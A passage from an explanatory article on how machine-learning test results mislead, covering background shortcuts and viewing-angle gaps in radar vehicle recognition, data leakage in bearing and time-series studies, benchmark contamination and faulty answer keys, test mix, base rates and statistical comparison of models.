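If blacking out part of a chip after training lowers accuracy, the cause could be the missing information or the network's lack of training on chips with blacked-out areas. Shaya avoided this ambiguity by training a separate network for each kind of masked chip and testing it on chips masked in the same way.

He did this on MSTAR and on ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built to replace it. ATRNet-STAR contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone at four depression angles and in five settings, from bare soil to a city. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but each appears in two coordinate systems. Shaya used one version of each, 97,375 in all. The dataset has several official training and test splits. One divides the images at random, which can put near-duplicates in both sets. Another trains on the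 two simplest settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tests on a city, a factory and woodland.

Each network received one of four inputs: the whole chip, the background only (with a black square over the vehicle), the target only (with everything outside the square blacked out), or a map of which pixels were masked, with no radar image. The square was the same size for every vehicle within a test, so it could not reveal how big the vehicle was. The map was included because vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, so the square's position might have been a clue. Shaya ran each test three times with ConvNeXt-Small, a network already trained on photographs, and averaged the results.

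| Input (accuracy in percent) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, scenes used in training | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

ConvNeXt-Small still identified 73.3 percent of MSTAR vehicles correctly when a black square 96 pixels wide covered the centre of each chip, leaving only a 16-pixel frame around the edge. That frame starts nearly 10 metres from the centre, clear of a vehicle up to 10 metres long. Some shadows probably reached it, because at a depression angle of 15 degrees a shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high. A smaller network scored 80.6 percent on whole chips and 39.9 percent from a frame only 8 pixels wide.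 That frame starts about 11 metres from the centre, roughly where the shadow of a vehicle 3 metres high would end, so the result does not clearly rule out shadows. Shrinking the square to 64 pixels exposed much more of each shadow but raised ConvNeXt-Small's accuracy only to 74.9 percent, so most of the information in the frame probably comes from the ground.

The same check is less conclusive on ATRNet-STAR, because its pixels cover less ground and more of each shadow falls outside the square. Testing in new scenes gives better evidence. A network trained on backgrounds alone scored 75.6 percent in the scenes it had trained on and 6.9 percent in new ones, hardly more than the 5.2 percent from mask position. If the network had relied heavily on shadows, it should have kept some of its accuracy in the new scenes, although shadows are harder to see among buildings and trees.

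A high background-only score shows that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole chips uses it. The results in the new scenes are evidence that it does. The network that received the background scored 22.8 percent there and the one that didn't scored 30.8, because the background that had helped in training was now misleading the network. The gap appeared in all three new scenes, ranging from 4 points in woodland to nearly 9 at the factory.

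Reliance on the background explains only part of the failure. Accuracy on whole chips fell by 74 points between the old scenes and the new ones, and masking the background recovered 8 of them. The typical vehicle filled only about a third of the square the mask left visible, so a tighter mask might have recovered more. But Liu and colleagues also describe causes that no mask can remove. Buildings and trees hide parts of the vehicle, and nearby trees add their own echoes on top of it.

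Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint with public code that he wrote with help from an AI model. His MSTAR result agrees with work going back to 2004. His whole-chip score on new scenes falls within the range that the ATRNet-STAR paper reports for 15 methods (12.9 to 33.6 percent for networks that use ordinary radar images). The background controls on ATRNet-STAR, and the experiments on pretraining and viewing angle described below, come only from Shaya's paper.

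### Does pretraining on radar images help?

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar images, relies more on the background than ConvNeXt-Small, which was pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X first learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images, and Shaya then fine-tuned it on the same masked chips as ConvNeXt. On whole chips it did no better than ConvNeXt, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt on each. He suggests that filling in hidden patches of grass teaches a network a lot about the background, but he has not tested this.

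The higher scores show that SARATR-X can get more out of the background when it has nothing else. The evidence that it also uses the background more when the vehicle is visible is weaker. Masking the background in new scenes raised its score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a small difference for three runs of each. On whole chips in new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent, below ConvNeXt, although it ranks above ConvNeXt on the official benchmark. Neither result suggests that radar pretraining solves the problem.

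### Attempts to remove the background

The obvious remedy is to remove the background from the image. Heiligers and Huizing tried this in 2018 with a network that scored 97.6 percent on whole MSTAR chips and, by their analysis, relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. With only the segmented vehicles, accuracy was 97.2 percent, so segmentation barely reduces accuracy on this benchmark. Accurate outlines are hard to get, however. SARBake, a widely used set of outlines for MSTAR, comes from 3D computer models of the vehicles, and Li and colleagues found that some of its outlines don't match the radar image. A system in the field would have to outline a vehicle before identifying it, and Dong and colleagues note that automatic segmentation can lose detail from the vehicle itself.

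A second approach keeps the background but breaks its link with the vehicle type. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 percent when they swapped the clutter in the test chips, and that they proposed training on swapped clutter. Peng and colleagues mix clutter from different chips and train the network to produce the same internal features for a vehicle whatever surrounds it. Pasting a vehicle into new clutter cannot reproduce the energy that would bounce between the vehicle and its surroundings. Liu and colleagues similarly criticise tests that imitate obstruction by blanking out pixels, since real trees and buildings look quite different on radar.

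Li and colleagues tried a more limited change, rescaling the clutter in each chip so that its brightness relative to the vehicle varied randomly within the same narrow range for every vehicle type. The networks then relied less on clutter, which confirmed that brightness was one of the cues. But the larger networks still used the clutter, apparently because the rescaling had preserved the texture of the ground.

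The largest reported gains come from Dong and colleagues, who use the language of causal inference. They treat the background as a confounder, something that distorts the apparent relation between vehicle and label, and add a second network that scales the first network's features up or down. The aim is to strengthen features of the vehicle and weaken those of the background. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{cr}}^{(i)}$$

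where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, each $L_{\text{cr}}^{(i)}$ is the same penalty calculated from one set of rescaled features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On the standard MSTAR test the method raised the accuracy of a network called VGG16 from 92.8 to 98.6 percent, and that of A-ConvNet from 98.4 to 99.2. On a four-type test at a depression angle of 30 degrees, VGG16 improved from 96.4 to 98.4 percent.

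The scores did improve, but this is weak evidence that the method removed the background's influence. Nothing in the formula identifies which features belong to the vehicle. Both terms reward correct labels, and on MSTAR a feature of the grass can help predict the label, so training does not clearly push the second network to suppress it. Dong and colleagues tested only on MSTAR, where a network that made better use of the grass could also have scored higher. Their preliminary experiment offers some support, since VGG16 and another network both did better as more of the background was cropped away. A test on unfamiliar ground would be more convincing, and Shaya leaves comparing such remedies under a change of scene to later work.

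### Gaps in viewing angle

MSTAR's standard test also keeps the viewing angle almost constant, with a two-degree difference between training and testing. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, which has depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, to test how larger gaps affect performance. He trained networks on each of the 14 possible selections of one, two or three angles and tested them on the angles left out. Each network trained on a total of 230 chips per vehicle type, so that adding an angle did not add data.

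Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent on new chips from that angle. Training on more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy, because its chips replaced more useful ones from nearer the test angle. Accuracy at 45 degrees was 71.0 percent after training at 30 degrees alone and 63.9 percent after training at 15 and 30. Shaya acknowledges that the result might be different with much more data per angle.

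These averages cover a wide range. At the same 15-degree gap, accuracy varied from 37 to 73 percent depending on the angles, and 60 degrees was the hardest angle to generalise to. Shaya suggests that shadows and other image features change fastest at steep angles, but shadow length changes most between 15 and 30 degrees. Layover, in which the top of a tall object appears shifted towards the radar, is a better candidate explanation because the shift grows faster at steeper angles.

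Recognition systems usually compare an image with a reference library of known vehicles, and real libraries have gaps. To imitate such a gap, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and the other 10 at only one, then tested them at the second angle. He rotated the groups so that each type in turn lacked training images at the second angle. Those types had the same number of training images as in the earlier experiment, where no type had images at the test angle.

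| Training angle of missing types → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 do | Missing-type chips given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Completing the library for other vehicles made the missing ones harder to recognise. In about 98 percent of the errors in the last row, the network chose one of the 30 library types, compared with the 77 percent expected if errors were spread evenly over all the wrong types. The network seems to have learned to label images that look as if they were taken at 60 degrees as one of the types it had been trained on at that angle. This is another shortcut, based on the viewing angle instead of the grass. The network scored 68.6 percent on the library types at 60 degrees,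 so an overall score based mostly on them would largely hide the problem.

Shaya's experiment doesn't establish that the network was confident in these errors, though he describes them as confident misidentifications. His tables record which name the network chose but not its confidence, and a standard classifier has to choose one of its 40 names for any image.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program that had performed well when conditions were perfect. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor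 looking for several missiles from nearly straight above. The article's title gives the program's own estimate of its success rate as 90 percent, but Simpson said, "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time."

The 90 percent in the headline is the algorithm's confidence in its own answers, not its accuracy under the original conditions. Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", when it was actually right about a quarter of the time. This could mean that its average confidence was 90 percent, or that it was confident about nine images in ten. He gave no accuracy for the first sensor. A 2026 Air Force Times article reports the confidence correctly but says the 25 percent accuracy occurred "in real conditions", whereas Simpson was describing a test.

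No test report appears to be public, so the number of images, the type of sensors and the scoring method are unknown. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, and nobody outside the programme can tell how much each contributed. Simpson blamed the training data. The figures come from a general's spoken summary, and they are consistent with Shaya's angle results but don't confirm them.

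If the 90 percent figure is roughly right, an operator could not have used the program's confidence to catch its errors. Shaya proposes checking the viewing angle instead. The angle is normally available, so a system can calculate how far it is from that of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. In Simpson's example, the change from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one would have been known before the algorithm ran.

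## Leakage, reused test sets and wrong answer keys

A test item is useful evidence only if the model could not have learned its answer beforehand. Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches the model during training or selection, raising the score without improving the model's ability. In radar, for example, the random split of ATRNet-STAR can put near-duplicate images in both the training and test sets.

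Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that found leakage affecting 294 papers in all. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. One review found errors in 156 of 171 papers on law. These counts can't give an overall rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. The totals are probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

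### One bearing in both sets

Bearings support the rotating shafts in engines and gearboxes. A damaged bearing vibrates differently, so researchers train models to recognise damage from vibration recordings. The most widely used recordings come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). Engineers there made small pits in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of each bearing, then recorded its vibration for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads. A random split puts recordings of the same bearing in both the training and test sets. A model can then learn to recognise the individual bearing and recall its label without learning how damage changes the vibration.

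Several earlier studies found that accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they tested on bearings not used in training. But holding back bearings for testing also leaves fewer to train on, which could explain part of the drop. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. Using the CWRU dataset, the researchers trained a network on three recordings, one for each type of fault, all with the same pit size and motor load. They then tested it on the same three bearings at other loads, and on bearings with other pit sizes. They repeated this for all twelve combinations of size and load, and ran similar experiments on datasets from Paderborn and Ottawa.

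The table shows AUROC averaged over fault types. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random recording with a given fault above a random recording without it, so random guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect model scores 100 percent. All three rows are for networks that received the frequency spectrum of the vibration.

| Dataset | New bearings | Training bearings under changed conditions | Unused ends of the training recordings |
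|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 64.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Ottawa | 90.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

The changed condition was motor load at CWRU, a combination of speed, load and force at Paderborn, and more severe damage to the same bearing at Ottawa. The smaller effect at Ottawa is unsurprising, because only the severe-fault recordings leaked. The Ottawa team also recorded each bearing both healthy and damaged, so identifying the bearing does not reveal the label.

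Many researchers treat a change of load as a realistic test. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that nine split their data by operating condition, eight split at random and one didn't explain its split. All 18 reported results above 94 percent, and most were above 99.

The 64 percent on CWRU comes from a harsh test, since the network had trained on only one bearing per fault type. With twelve faulty bearings in the training set, the best method reached 85.1 percent on new bearings. This was a random forest (a large group of decision trees) using measurements designed by engineers. The best neural network reached 74.5 percent. Even so, to catch 90 percent of outer-ring faults, the forest would raise a false alarm on about 42 percent of the recordings without such a fault.

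Leakage can also reverse a comparison between models. Vieira and colleagues simulated bearings for which no classifier could exceed 90.3 percent accuracy on new bearings. When the test included bearings from the training set, logistic regression scored above that limit and beat a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree did better when there were at least four bearings to train on. Logistic regression could memorise more bearings than the tree, which helped it only on the leaky test.

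Putting all recordings from one bearing in the same set, either training or test, prevents this leakage. This is difficult with the CWRU dataset, which has only one healthy bearing at each end of the motor. Some earlier researchers separated the faulty bearings correctly but left the same healthy ones in both sets. Vieira and colleagues instead trained on healthy recordings from one end and tested on those from the other. Because a sensor in a factory may also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings, they recommend splitting the data by groups of nearby sensors or by whole machines.

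### Splitting by flight or by engine

*Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019) illustrates the choice of split with a model that predicts students' marks. Holding out individual students tests how well the model predicts marks for new students at schools already in its data, while holding out whole schools tests how well it predicts marks at a new school. A simple random split can mix the two tests, in proportions that depend on how the data were sampled.

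The same choice arises in monitoring jet engines. Suppose, as an invented example, that an airline wants to detect faults from unusually high exhaust temperatures. After corrections for weather and thrust, the temperature of healthy engine $i$ on flight $j$ is

$$T_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the fleet average, $a_i$ is how much hotter or cooler that engine normally runs, and $e_{ij}$ is the variation from flight to flight. Both variations follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees between engines and 5 degrees between flights.

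A model trained on many flights from every engine learns each engine's normal temperature. If the engineers split the data at random by flight, the model's typical error on the test set is 5 degrees. If they split by engine, the model has no data on the test engines and can only predict the fleet average, so its typical error is $\sqrt{15^2+5^2}$, or 15.8 degrees. The first figure is correct for tomorrow's flights by engines the airline already monitors, and the second is correct for an engine that arrives next month.

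Suppose the airline sets an alarm at 15 degrees above the predicted temperature. Splitting the data by flight implies a false alarm on about one healthy flight in 740. On new engines the rate would be about one in six, with most of the false alarms on engines that naturally run hot.

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when test items depend on training items, unless the claim is about cases that depend on the training items in the same way. They cite a study of a model that was said to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but was tested on other images of patients in the training set. Developers of a runway detector would need to keep whole flights out of the training set to support a claim about future approaches to known airports, and whole airports to support a claim about new ones.

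Segments from one bearing, like frames from one approach, are not independent evidence. A test set from the Ottawa data has up to 240 one-second segments from only eight bearings.

### Training on the future

In a random split of a time series, many test moments fall between two training moments. If the measured quantity changes slowly, a model can do well by interpolating between them, which it cannot do when predicting the future. Keevers describes the usual alternative, in which developers train on one block of time and test on a later one, often with a gap between them, then move both blocks forward and repeat. Sometimes a split has to separate the data by both time and unit, for example by training on older flights to some airports and testing on later flights to others.

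*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes leakage in malware detection. Attackers keep changing their software, so if a detector is trained on samples from after the test period, its training data includes examples of attacks that would have been new at the time.

A model tested in time order can still fail if conditions later change. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza activity from web searches and reproduced official US figures in 2007, but between 2009 and 2012 it got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong. The exact cause is unclear, though Keevers notes that both the search engine and people's behaviour had changed. He regards cross-validation as an initial assessment when conditions change over time, and recommends monitoring the model after deployment.

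### Preparing the data before splitting it

Before training, developers often rescale their inputs, fill in missing values, duplicate rare cases or select the most informative inputs. If they do this before splitting off the test set, information from the test set influences the model. Rescaling with an average that includes the test items will often make little difference, but duplicating rare cases can put copies of the same record in both sets. Selecting inputs by how well they predict all the labels, including those in the test set, uses the test answers directly. Developers can avoid these problems by splitting the data first, working out each step on the training set alone, and applying it unchanged to the test set.

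Kapoor and Narayanan investigated leakage in research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine-learning models had appeared far better than logistic regression. They found leakage in all four papers that made this comparison. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others reused a filled-in dataset incorrectly, and the fourth included inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

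None of these errors was visible from reading the papers, so an assessor who relies on a test report also needs the data and code used to produce it.

Splitting the data correctly would not have removed the proxies. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure with the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input. Someone who knows the field has to check whether each input would be available when the model makes its prediction.

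### Choosing a model on the test set

A test set also loses its independence when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they try 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 95 percent, on the same 300 test items. Each model will make 15 errors on average, but some will make fewer by luck. If the models' errors are independent, the luckiest model will typically make only six or seven, for a score of about 98 percent. That score overstates the model's true accuracy by nearly three percentage points, even though no model trained on a test item. Real models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the overstatement.

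Adjusting a detection threshold on the test set is another form of selection, as is removing blurred photographs after seeing that the model gets them wrong. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading computer-security conferences for ten methodological pitfalls, including these uses of test data, and found at least three in each paper.

A research field can also overuse a test set even when each team follows the rules. Keevers describes how test sets become less reliable as teams build on the methods that scored best, because information about the test items gradually leaks into the choice of methods.

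Developers can prevent much of this by making every such choice on the validation set. If there is too little data for a separate validation set, they can use nested cross-validation, in which they choose the model using an inner round of splits and test it in an outer round on data not used to choose it. Competitions go further and have a third party keep the test data hidden. In a safety project, the same rule should apply to repairs. If a detector fails its acceptance test and engineers use the failures to fix it, those items become development data, and the next test needs new ones.

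### Test questions on the web

Language models train on large amounts of web text, which may include published benchmark questions and their answers. This is called contamination. Benchmark creators usually don't control a model's training data, so they can't prevent contamination by splitting their own data more carefully.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. It has 500 tasks from public projects, and automated tests check the model's code. OpenAI released it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, partly because of contamination. Whale Alert's news summary, *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), reports that OpenAI's auditors found GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini reproducing exact fixes from the original projects.

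OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. According to Whale Alert, models that scored about 70 percent on the old benchmark scored about 23 percent on the public part of the new one. The designers also made the new tasks longer, so that drop doesn't measure contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on those 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Because the tasks are public, the scores alone can't distinguish better programming from exposure to the answers.

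Unpublished questions reduce this risk. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that its creators kept off the web for this reason. Evaluators can also use questions that had no known answer when the model was trained. Epoch AI (2026) tests models on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of them, all after the published knowledge cutoff of every model tested. The equivalent for a runway detector is to test it on flights recorded after developers froze the model.

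### Wrong answers in the key

Even a fully independent test gives a misleading score if its answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set. Larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones.

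The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the fraction of items with a wrong label, $a$ the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and $m$ the fraction of mislabelled items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is

$$S=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

A perfect model has $a=1$ and $m=0$, so it scores $1-e$. If 3 percent of labels are wrong, it scores 97 percent. A model that is right on 98.5 percent of the correctly labelled items and repeats 60 percent of the wrong labels scores $0.97\times98.5+0.03\times60$, or 97.3 percent. This is higher than the perfect model's score, even though the second model gives a wrong answer on at least 3.3 percent of all items.

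If a fraction $e$ of a test's labels are wrong, a score above $1-e$ is a warning sign, because the model must be repeating some of the errors. With 3 percent of labels wrong, a model that scores 99 percent must be repeating at least two thirds of them. The true accuracy can be up to $e$ above or below the score. A test with 1 percent label errors therefore cannot, by itself, show that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases.

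SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests as its answer key, and these had already been carefully reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept the best 500. The 2026 audit re-examined 138 of the 500, all tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Whale Alert's summary reports flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required function names that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8 percent they checked for unrelated features.

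That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. If passing any of them required knowledge of the original fix, a model that had not seen the fixes could score at most 83.6 percent. A lucky guess at a function name could raise this a little, but a much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the fixes.

The 59.4 percent cannot be applied to the other 362 tasks, because the auditors chose tasks that a model had struggled with. That selection works well for finding tests that reject correct solutions, but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones. Rechecking labels only where the model disagrees with them creates the same problem, because corrections can only raise the score and items where the model matches a wrong key are never checked. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items that the model apparently got right.

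FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives 338 problems after the update, so there were 350 before it, and 147 of those (42 percent) contained errors. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58 percent on the original version.

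According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The faulty answer key was therefore still somewhat useful for comparing models, but it seriously understated their abilities. Secrecy may have made the errors harder to catch, since few outsiders could check problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve.

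Arp and colleagues warn against removing items with doubtful labels from test data. These items, like frames too blurred to label, are often the hard cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which probably made its results too optimistic. If annotators cannot agree where a runway begins, engineers can keep the image and settle the answer with better evidence, such as the aircraft's surveyed position when the camera took the picture.

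## How the test mix and the metric decide which model wins

A test with a correct answer key and no leakage can still favour the wrong model. Its score is an average, and the people who built the test chose how many items come from each condition and which errors count, so different choices can change which model wins.

### Day images and night images

In another invented example, an operator is choosing between two runway detectors. Model A finds the runway in 99 percent of day images and 80 percent of night images. Model B finds it in 96 percent of day images and 92 percent of night images.

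| Share of day images in the test | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | 96.0% | A |
| 90% | 97.1% | 95.6% | A |
| 80% | 95.2% | 95.2% | Tie |
| 50% | 89.5% | 94.0% | B |
| 0% | 80.0% | 92.0% | B |

Model A scores 3 points higher than the other model on day images and 12 points lower on night images. It therefore has the higher overall score only if the test has more than four day images for every night image, or more than 80 percent day images.

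The same thing can happen with any number of conditions. Let $w_k$ be the share of test items from condition $k$, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the two models' accuracies in that condition. The difference between their overall scores is

$$S_A-S_B=\sum_k w_k\,(a_k-b_k)$$

If model A is better than model B in every condition, A wins on any test mix. If each model is better in some conditions, the winner depends on the mix, which the overall scores don't show.

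So developers need to report results for each condition. An operator can then put its own proportions into the formula, which is the same calculation as reweighting. A flying school that rarely flies after dark might choose A, and a cargo airline that flies mostly at night would choose B. If the detector has to work at night, the operator may not want an average at all, because model A's night score of 80 percent may rule it out however few of the flights are at night.

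Reporting scores by condition requires enough images of each condition. If only 100 of a test's 1,000 images show night landings, the standard error of A's night score is 4 points. The breakdown can also be too coarse, since one model may do better on lit runways at night and the other on unlit ones.

Comparing published scores from two different tests is even riskier. A third detector that scores 99.5 percent by day and 85 percent by night beats A in both conditions. But if its developers tested it on equal numbers of day and night images, they would report about 92 percent, below the 97.1 percent that A gets on the test with 90 percent day images.

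### Rare events and false alarms

The proportion that matters most for a detector of rare events is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the target population. Suppose a detector inspects 100,000 turbine blades, of which 100 are cracked. It detects 99 percent of the cracked blades and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the sound ones. That makes 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an engineer who takes the engine apart after each alarm will find a cracked blade only about 9 percent of the time.

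In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate,

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

This quantity is called precision. On a test set with equal numbers of cracked and sound blades, the same detector would have a precision of 99 percent. To reach even 50 percent in service, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Arp and colleagues describe a detector with the same two rates that produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones when about one case in a hundred is real. They use the term "base-rate fallacy" for interpreting such rates without considering how rare the event is.

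Accuracy is an even worse guide. The blade detector classifies 99 percent of the blades correctly, but a detector that never gave an alarm would classify 99.9 percent of them correctly.

Arp and colleagues ran an experiment on Android malware in which accuracy hid a large drop in detection. They trained a classifier, using the inputs of DREBIN, a published malware detector, on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, because ten in every eleven apps were harmless. Recall, the share of malicious apps that the classifier caught, fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent, so it missed more than four times as many. In the first experiment, the web address of Google Play had been one of its strongest clues that an app was harmless, so it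 had partly learned to tell the app stores apart.

The classifier's precision in the second experiment was 93 percent, but that figure depends on one app in eleven being malicious. If one app in 1,000 were malicious, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 12 percent. Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for rare events but warn that both can mislead when the test set contains too many such events.

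AUROC, the measure used for the bearing tests, does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with an excellent AUROC can still give mostly false alarms. AUROC also ignores the choice of threshold. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, tested classifiers on topics absent from their training data. The selected model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Its AUROC stayed high because it still mostly rated fake articles above genuine ones. But its threshold no longer suited the new articles, and resetting it would take labelled examples that a real deployment would not have.

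A model's score also needs to be compared with that of a simpler method. Arp and colleagues found that, on the same data, a simple linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding security flaws in source code. They recommend comparing a new model with simple models and with methods that involve no learning.

### How much of a lead is chance

A small lead on a test can be luck. The most informative way to compare two finished models is a paired comparison, which runs both on the same items. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores.

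Suppose model A makes 80 errors on 2,000 independent images and model B makes 100, a lead of one percentage point for A. If A is right and B wrong on $u$ of the $n$ images, and B is right and A wrong on $v$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

If $u$ is 30 and $v$ is 10, the standard error is 0.32 points and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points. If $u$ is 90 and $v$ is 70, the scores are the same, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so chance could explain the lead. Someone who has only the two scores can't tell these cases apart.

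Research papers usually make a broader claim, that one method of building models is better than another, and testing it involves more randomness. Training starts from random settings and takes the examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effects on five tasks, including image recognition and language processing, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They varied one source of randomness at a time and repeated the training 200 times for each.

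Resampling the data caused the most variation in scores. Changing the random starting settings (the seed) generally caused less than half as much variance, and the search for good hyperparameters, such as how fast the model learns, caused about as much as the seed. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement published as a new best result. A team that repeats its training with several seeds on one fixed split of the data therefore misses the largest source of variation.

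In their study, 100 repetitions with a new hyperparameter search each time took 1,070 hours of computing. Searching once and then varying everything else took 21 hours and gave much more reliable estimates than varying only the starting settings.

To decide between two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that one outperforms the other. Researchers split the data at random $k$ times, train and test both methods on each split, and count how often A has the lower error $\hat{R}$:

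$$P(A>B)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{R}_i^A<\hat{R}_i^B\right]$$

Under the proposed rule, model A counts as better than model B if the confidence interval for the probability that A outperforms B lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. In simulations, this rule produced false claims of improvement about 5 percent of the time and missed about 30 percent of real improvements. Comparing single runs produced false claims about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of real improvements.

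Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90 percent of real improvements, largely because the threshold was high. The averages had to differ by about two standard deviations, a threshold chosen to match typical published gains. If results follow a bell curve, a model with that large an advantage wins about 92 percent of the time, but the simulation counted an improvement as real if the model won at least 75 percent of the time. The rule was bound to miss most improvements between those two levels.

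The proposed rule has two weaknesses for a safety decision. An upper end above 0.75 means only that the data don't exclude a probability that high. The rule also counts wins without measuring their size, so a method could pass by winning 80 percent of the splits by a tenth of a point and losing the others by ten points.

None of these calculations corrects for the test mix, so even a highly significant lead for model A on mostly day images wouldn't make it the right choice for the cargo airline.

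### The spacecraft collision competition

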